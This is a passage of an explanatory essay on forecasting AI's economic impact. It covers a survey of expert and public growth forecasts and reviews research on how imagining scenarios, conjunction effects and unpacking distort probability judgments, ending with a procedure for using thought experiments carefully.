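The final groups were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only 3% of the invited experts completed it, so those who did may be unusual. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for some of the imbalance, such as the large number of Europeans.

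Everyone received three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the "rapid" scenario, "AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks." AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days. AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and it can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize and negotiate its contract. Robots can help in any home or factory. A system counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

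This scenario roughly describes a human-level machine that can also do physical work. The economists gave it a 14% chance of being the best description of 2030. The median forecasts of annual growth were as follows.

| Group | Late 2040s, all things considered | Late 2020s, rapid scenario | Late 2040s, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
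| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The American economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, so the figures in the first column imply almost no change in the growth rate. Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' answers for the rapid scenario as growth of about 4% a year. The American economy grew that fast from 1951 to 1973, without machines anything like those in the scenario. An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, while one growing at 30%, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, doubles in less than three.

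The researchers then asked why people's forecasts differ. Someone's overall forecast depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is and how fast she thinks the economy would grow in it, or approximately

growth = P(slow) × g(slow) + P(moderate) × g(moderate) + P(rapid) × g(rapid)

Suppose an economist gives the three scenarios, from slow to rapid, probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and expects growth of 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.5% in them (the first two growth rates are invented). Her overall forecast is about 2.6%. Doubling the probability of the rapid scenario to 28% and cutting that of the slow one to 25% would raise the forecast by only 0.2 percentage points, while keeping her probabilities and raising her growth forecast for the rapid scenario to 10% would raise it by 0.9 points.

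When Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement about the long run, they found that it came mainly from different beliefs about what very capable machines would do to the economy, and less from differences over how soon such machines would arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the technology. Better measurements of AI's abilities may therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

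### Whether the respondents imagined the machines

The economists may have failed to imagine what they had agreed to suppose. Some of their other answers support this. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes every clerk and paralegal, yet they expected the share of workers in white-collar jobs to be about the same in 2050 as today. Supposing rapid progress also made no clear difference to how they ranked occupations by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030. They had all seen the historical data before giving a number, which makes it easy to start from 2.4% and add a little.

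But the respondents gave defensible reasons for their answers. The economists most often mentioned slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars, an ageing population, and the possibility that people would leave work in large numbers or riot. The instructions had told them that the scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. A modest answer follows from the belief that some slow input will limit output, however good the machines are.

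The AI experts' answers are also evidence that the forecasts don't simply reflect a lack of imagination. About half of this group work at companies that build or apply leading AI models and have presumably pictured such machines before. Their median of 5.3% was the highest of any group, but it was still far closer to the economists' figure than to 30%.

The respondents were less sure than the medians suggest. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a one in ten chance that growth would be above 7% by the late 2040s and a one in ten chance that it would be below 1%. The economists' ranges were much narrower when they forecast growth without assuming a particular scenario.

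Slow adoption explains the figure for the late 2020s well, since machines that appear by 2030 can't have changed much by then. It is less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had fifteen years or more to adopt machines as cheap and reliable as people, and the machines could have helped them reorganise. A forecast of 3.5% for that period requires either a very long delay or a bottleneck that the machines can't relieve. Some of the economists probably had one of these in mind, and others probably added a percentage point to the usual figure.

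A follow-up survey could separate the two groups by asking each respondent what would hold growth back, then asking for a new forecast with that obstacle removed. For example, a respondent who said firms would be slow to adopt the machines would forecast growth in an economy where every firm already uses them. If her first forecast really relied on slow adoption, she should raise it a good deal or name another obstacle. If she stays at 3.5% and can't say why, she probably never took the machines into account.

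## What imagining a future does to judgement, and what it can prove

Asking the economists to picture the machines more vividly might improve their forecasts or distort them, because people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it.

### Imagining an event and expecting it

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Asking some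 students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same effect in 1982 for personal events, such as committing a crime or winning a prize. They also asked some householders in Arizona to imagine themselves using cable television, which was then new. These people were later more than twice as likely to subscribe as people who had only heard about its advantages.

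Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper), students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about them. But students who had to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. The woman with the better assistant can easily picture an office with a slightly better machine, but an economy that doubles every year is hard to picture, as the inflamed liver was for the students. If she tries and fails, she may take her failure as evidence against such an economy.

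Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and offered an explanation. To imagine a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. They then find it hard to give the alternatives the same attention. If he is right, the problem applies to every exercise that begins with "suppose that", even a careful one.

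Repeatedly imagining an event can further inflate how plausible it seems. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. Each student imagined 90 encounters that might happen within five years, a third pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day the students imagined half the encounters four times and the rest once, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Ratings for unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 after one round and 2.77 after four. Ratings for pleasant ones rose from 2.47 to 2.81, while those for neutral ones hardly changed.

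The students' low first ratings for unpleasant encounters were sensible. The researchers later questioned 15 of the students, who expected only 18% of their experiences over the next five years to be negative and 44% to be neutral. After four rounds, the students rated all three kinds as about equally plausible, so repetition had erased a reasonable distinction. People who think about AI for a living spend years imagining either catastrophe or abundance, so they should probably expect both to feel more plausible than the evidence warrants, although imagining encounters with a friend and a cell phone is quite different from imagining the end of the world.

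A later study, *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023), found limits to this. In its first experiment, 32 young adults imagined events that either fitted their plans for the next month or didn't. After three rounds they pictured the events in more detail, but their belief that the events would happen hadn't changed. In the second experiment, 69 people imagined events they were sure about and events they weren't. Belief rose only for the uncertain events, with the odds of a higher rating 75% greater after the third round than after the first. Knowledge of one's own life apparently protects against the effect. Nobody has comparable knowledge of 2046, so the woman has little protection when she imagines it.

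Imagining risks can still be useful. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which people judged the pandemic's risks better after an exercise that paired imagined consequences with facts. Without the facts, a vivid case can shift the estimates of people who were already about right.

### Why a longer story is more convincing

Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this can't be right. In general,

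P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since the last term can't be above 1, adding B can never make A more probable. Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who invented Linda, called the mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper.

They also tested it on people who made forecasts professionally. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

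Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves. The first group of forecasters may not have thought of Poland. If so, the second group had learned of a way relations could break down and could reasonably give a higher number. Failing to think of an obvious cause would still be a mistake, but a different one from self-contradiction.

This defence doesn't work for another of the experiments, in which 115 students saw both statements. They were asked whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% of the students chose it. When the question was changed so that the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, errors fell to 29%. The students seem to have been responding to the link between age and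 heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen.

Some critics thought the fallacy came mostly from ambiguous wording. Wong, Cheng and Feldman tested this in a replication with 1,032 people, using different versions of "and". The effect held for Linda, one of two characters they tried, and they found no support for the wording explanation.

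### Five steps at 80% each

Suppose the woman writes a story about how her firm might stop employing report writers by 2046. Each step seems 80% likely to her, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can write reports as well as she does | 80% | 80% |
| It costs less than she does | 80% | 64% |
| The regulator accepts reports without a human author | 80% | 51% |
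| Her firm reorganises around the machine | 80% | 41% |
| The firm keeps no writers for unusual cases | 80% | 33% |

She would bet on each step, though she should bet against all of them happening. A good editor would add a sixth step explaining why the regulator gave way, which would make the story more convincing but even less probable.

But 33% is the probability of this one story, and she wants to know how likely it is that nobody at her firm will write reports. That could also happen if a rival without any writers took all the firm's customers, or if the law stopped requiring reports. If there is a 30% chance of something like this when her story fails, the total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%.

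Her 80% figures are also easy to get wrong. By the fourth step, she should be imagining a world with a cheap, capable and legal machine, which the firm's competitors can buy too. If she is still thinking of her present boss, who took three years to replace the printers, her estimate will be too low. With 90% at every step, the whole story has a probability of 59%, and with 70% it has 17%. Someone who wants a low probability can usually get one by adding steps and estimating each without assuming that the earlier ones happened.

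Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios overrate a plan made of likely steps and underrate an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose twenty independent obstacles each have a 2% chance of stopping a firm from replacing its writers. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, yet each obstacle is too unlikely for anyone to write a story about it. This is a reason to distrust accounts of rapid change in which nothing goes wrong, and similar accounts of how a company will keep a dangerous machine under control.

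### Listing the ways something could happen

In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When another group estimated the same deaths separately, as heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates added up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

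P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. "Unpacking" a description, by listing the ways it could come true, usually increases its support. If "the firm will have no report writers" has a support of 1 and "the firm will have some" has 4, the woman puts the first at 20%. If listing three ways to lose the writers doubles its support to 2, she puts it at 33%, without any change in the world.

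Adding details to one story should lower its probability, whereas listing separate stories only reminds people of possibilities the outcome already included. If the woman had forgotten about rivals and changes in the law, her higher estimate after making such a list may be better than her old one. It will be worse if she gives each item a little probability just because it is on the page. She can test this by writing an equally long list of ways her firm might keep its writers. Support theory predicts that her estimate will fall again, and a large drop would show that making the first list had caused much of the rise.

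The theory requires the probabilities people give to two possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, to add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found totals both above and below that. The related finding that estimates depend on how someone divides up the possibilities has held up reasonably well. A 2025 replication with 603 Americans, described by Peer Community In, which reviews research plans and results, confirmed it in most of the scenarios tested, though the effects were weaker than in the original study. It is less clear whether changing people's estimates changes what they do. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel but had no direct effect on whether they would switch to the train.

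### Whether a thought experiment is an argument

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that imagining something never supplies evidence for it, even if it raises belief. In *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), he argued that thought experiments are ordinary arguments with picturesque details. Whatever people learn from one comes from premises they already held, so the conclusion can be no better supported than those premises.

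Norton's standard of proof is whether a thought experiment can be reconstructed as an argument. For example, Galileo argued against the view, which he attributed to Aristotle, that heavier things fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so the view is false. Norton can write this out as a short proof by contradiction that doesn't require picturing the stones.

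In *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998), Tamar Gendler replied to an earlier statement of Norton's view by arguing that the proof leaves Aristotle's followers several ways out. They could say that two stones tied together are neither quite one object nor quite two, and that their speed depends on how tightly they are tied. Logic doesn't forbid this, but it becomes ridiculous when people picture the stones and the string, because they see at once that a tighter knot won't change how fast the stones fall. On her account, imagining the case gives them a good reason to believe something they hadn't yet put into words.

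Norton can add "knots don't affect falling speed" to his list of premises, and the argument is complete again. Gendler can answer that people got the new premise by imagining the case. They may both be right, since he is mainly describing what supports the conclusion and she is describing how people come to see it. (James Robert Brown goes much further than either, and holds that a few thought experiments let people perceive laws of nature directly.)

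How reliably someone can imagine a future with AI depends a lot on what they already know. In another of Gendler's examples, someone works out whether four elephants would fit in a neighbour's living room. Most people can answer by picturing it, because they have seen elephants and living rooms. A research manager who imagines ten times as many staff sharing the same chips can similarly draw on years of watching people queue for equipment. But nobody has watched a thousand tireless machines share them, so a manager who pictures that may be inventing the answer. In that case it is safer to write down the premises, as Norton does.

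The missing premise in the example of the thousand machine researchers, for instance, is that thinking takes up most of the time in research. Once someone states that premise, people can argue about whether it is true without asking one another to try harder to imagine the scenario.

### Turning the knobs

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticize the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Dennett later applied the term to good thought experiments as well, and in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) he passed on Douglas Hofstadter's advice to "turn all the knobs", which means changing each detail of a thought experiment to see whether the conclusion still holds. If the Chinese room's rules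 fill a small book, it seems obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But real conversation would need an enormous and elaborate set of rules, and it is much less obvious whether a system containing them would understand.

A verdict that changes doesn't make the exercise worthless, because the change shows which setting the verdict depended on. In the twelve-month example about faster research, thinking took half the time and experiments the other half. If f is the fraction of time spent thinking, and researchers think k times as fast while experiments take as long as before, progress speeds up by a factor of

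1 / (f/k + 1 − f)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 20 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 91 times |

Someone who starts from 50% and changes only the speed of thinking will conclude that speed hardly matters beyond twentyfold, while someone who starts from 99% will conclude that it matters a great deal. Changing one setting at a time is therefore not enough, because the settings can affect one another and some of the interesting cases appear only when two of them change.

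Some assumptions are also harder to identify than others. The formula has no variable for whether faster researchers would choose different experiments, which was much of what people argued about with the three companies.

### Five kinds of conclusion

People often draw several conclusions from the same imagined case without noticing that each needs different support.

| Conclusion | Example | Further evidence it needs |
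|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | An insurer could run without report writers | A working example, or a check against known laws and limits |
| It follows from a supposition | If machines do all of AI researchers' work, AI research speeds up | The hidden premises, and reasons to think they would still hold |
| One factor matters most | Experiments limit research more than thinking does | Measurements of each factor, and of how far it could change |
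| It has some probability | There is a 20% chance that the firm has no writers in 2046 | Base rates, other ways it could happen, the forecaster's record |
| It will happen by some date | The last writer leaves in 2038 | The rate of progress, the distance left and the likely delays |

Imagining a case is most useful for the first two, but people can easily picture a wheel that turns for ever without power, so a clear picture is poor evidence that something is possible. Imagining a case works better against sweeping claims. One coherent case of a machine that writes excellent reports and can't do anything else is enough to refute the claim that a machine can't replace report writers unless it matches people at everything.

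Somebody has to measure the factors to say which matters most. The results in the table on thinking speed range from "hardly any difference" to "ninety-one times", and only a company's records could show which row applies to it. Records of past work would not be enough on their own, because the share of time spent waiting will rise as the thinking gets faster.

Someone who imagines a future can reasonably change her estimate of its probability if the exercise taught her something, such as a route she had overlooked. The experiments on imagination show that people often change their estimates even when they have learned nothing new. This is probably the most common way for thought experiments about AI to mislead. A writer carefully works out what would follow if machines could do research, and a reader who has spent an hour supposing that they can comes away thinking that they soon will, though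 the writer may not have claimed this.

Predicting a date takes even more information. Suppose a machine can handle one-hour tasks, and the woman's job will be safe until it can handle tasks a thousand times as long, which is about ten doublings. If the length doubles every four months, that takes a little over three years. If it doubles every seven months, that takes nearly six years, and her firm might then spend another ten years reorganising. She could imagine her last day at the office in great detail without learning any of these numbers.

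### A procedure

Someone who wants to use a thought experiment without being carried away by it could work through five steps. The woman might answer them like this.

1. Write the supposition. "By 2040, a machine can write any insurance report as well as I can, for a tenth of my salary." She also notes her present estimate that nobody at her firm will be writing reports in 2046, which is 10%. She needs it on paper before she starts, because she may misremember it afterwards.

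2. List what else would change. She starts with her rivals' and customers' machines, and with the years of weaker ones before 2040. If her list contains only good news or only bad news, she should keep going.

3. Vary one setting. She cuts the machine's cost from a tenth of her salary to a hundredth, and her verdict doesn't change. Then she supposes that a named person must read and sign each report, and it does. So she should look up what the regulator requires before she spends any more time on the price of computing. After trying the settings separately, she can try changing two together.

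4. Build the opposite case. She writes an equally detailed account of 2046 in which the firm still has all its writers. There is good experimental support for this step. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave 307 students case histories of two firefighters and, in most groups, asked them to explain a supposed link between taking risks and success. The students then rated the real link from 1, strongly negative, to 13, strongly positive. Those who had explained a negative link averaged 5.9, and those who had explained a positive one averaged 10.1. Students who explained two different possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the 8.2 of students who had explained nothing. The second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first, so an account in which the firm keeps half its writers might do as well. But it has to be plausible, as a further experiment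 showed, and it won't correct what she believed at the start. The case histories contained no link at all, which would have been a 7.

5. Record a probability, with a date and a way to settle it. Suppose she now feels like saying 25%. She should write down what she learned that justifies the extra 15 points. "Rivals could take all our customers, and I hadn't thought of that" is a reason to move some of the way. If she can find nothing except that the empty office now seems very real to her, she should go back to 10%.
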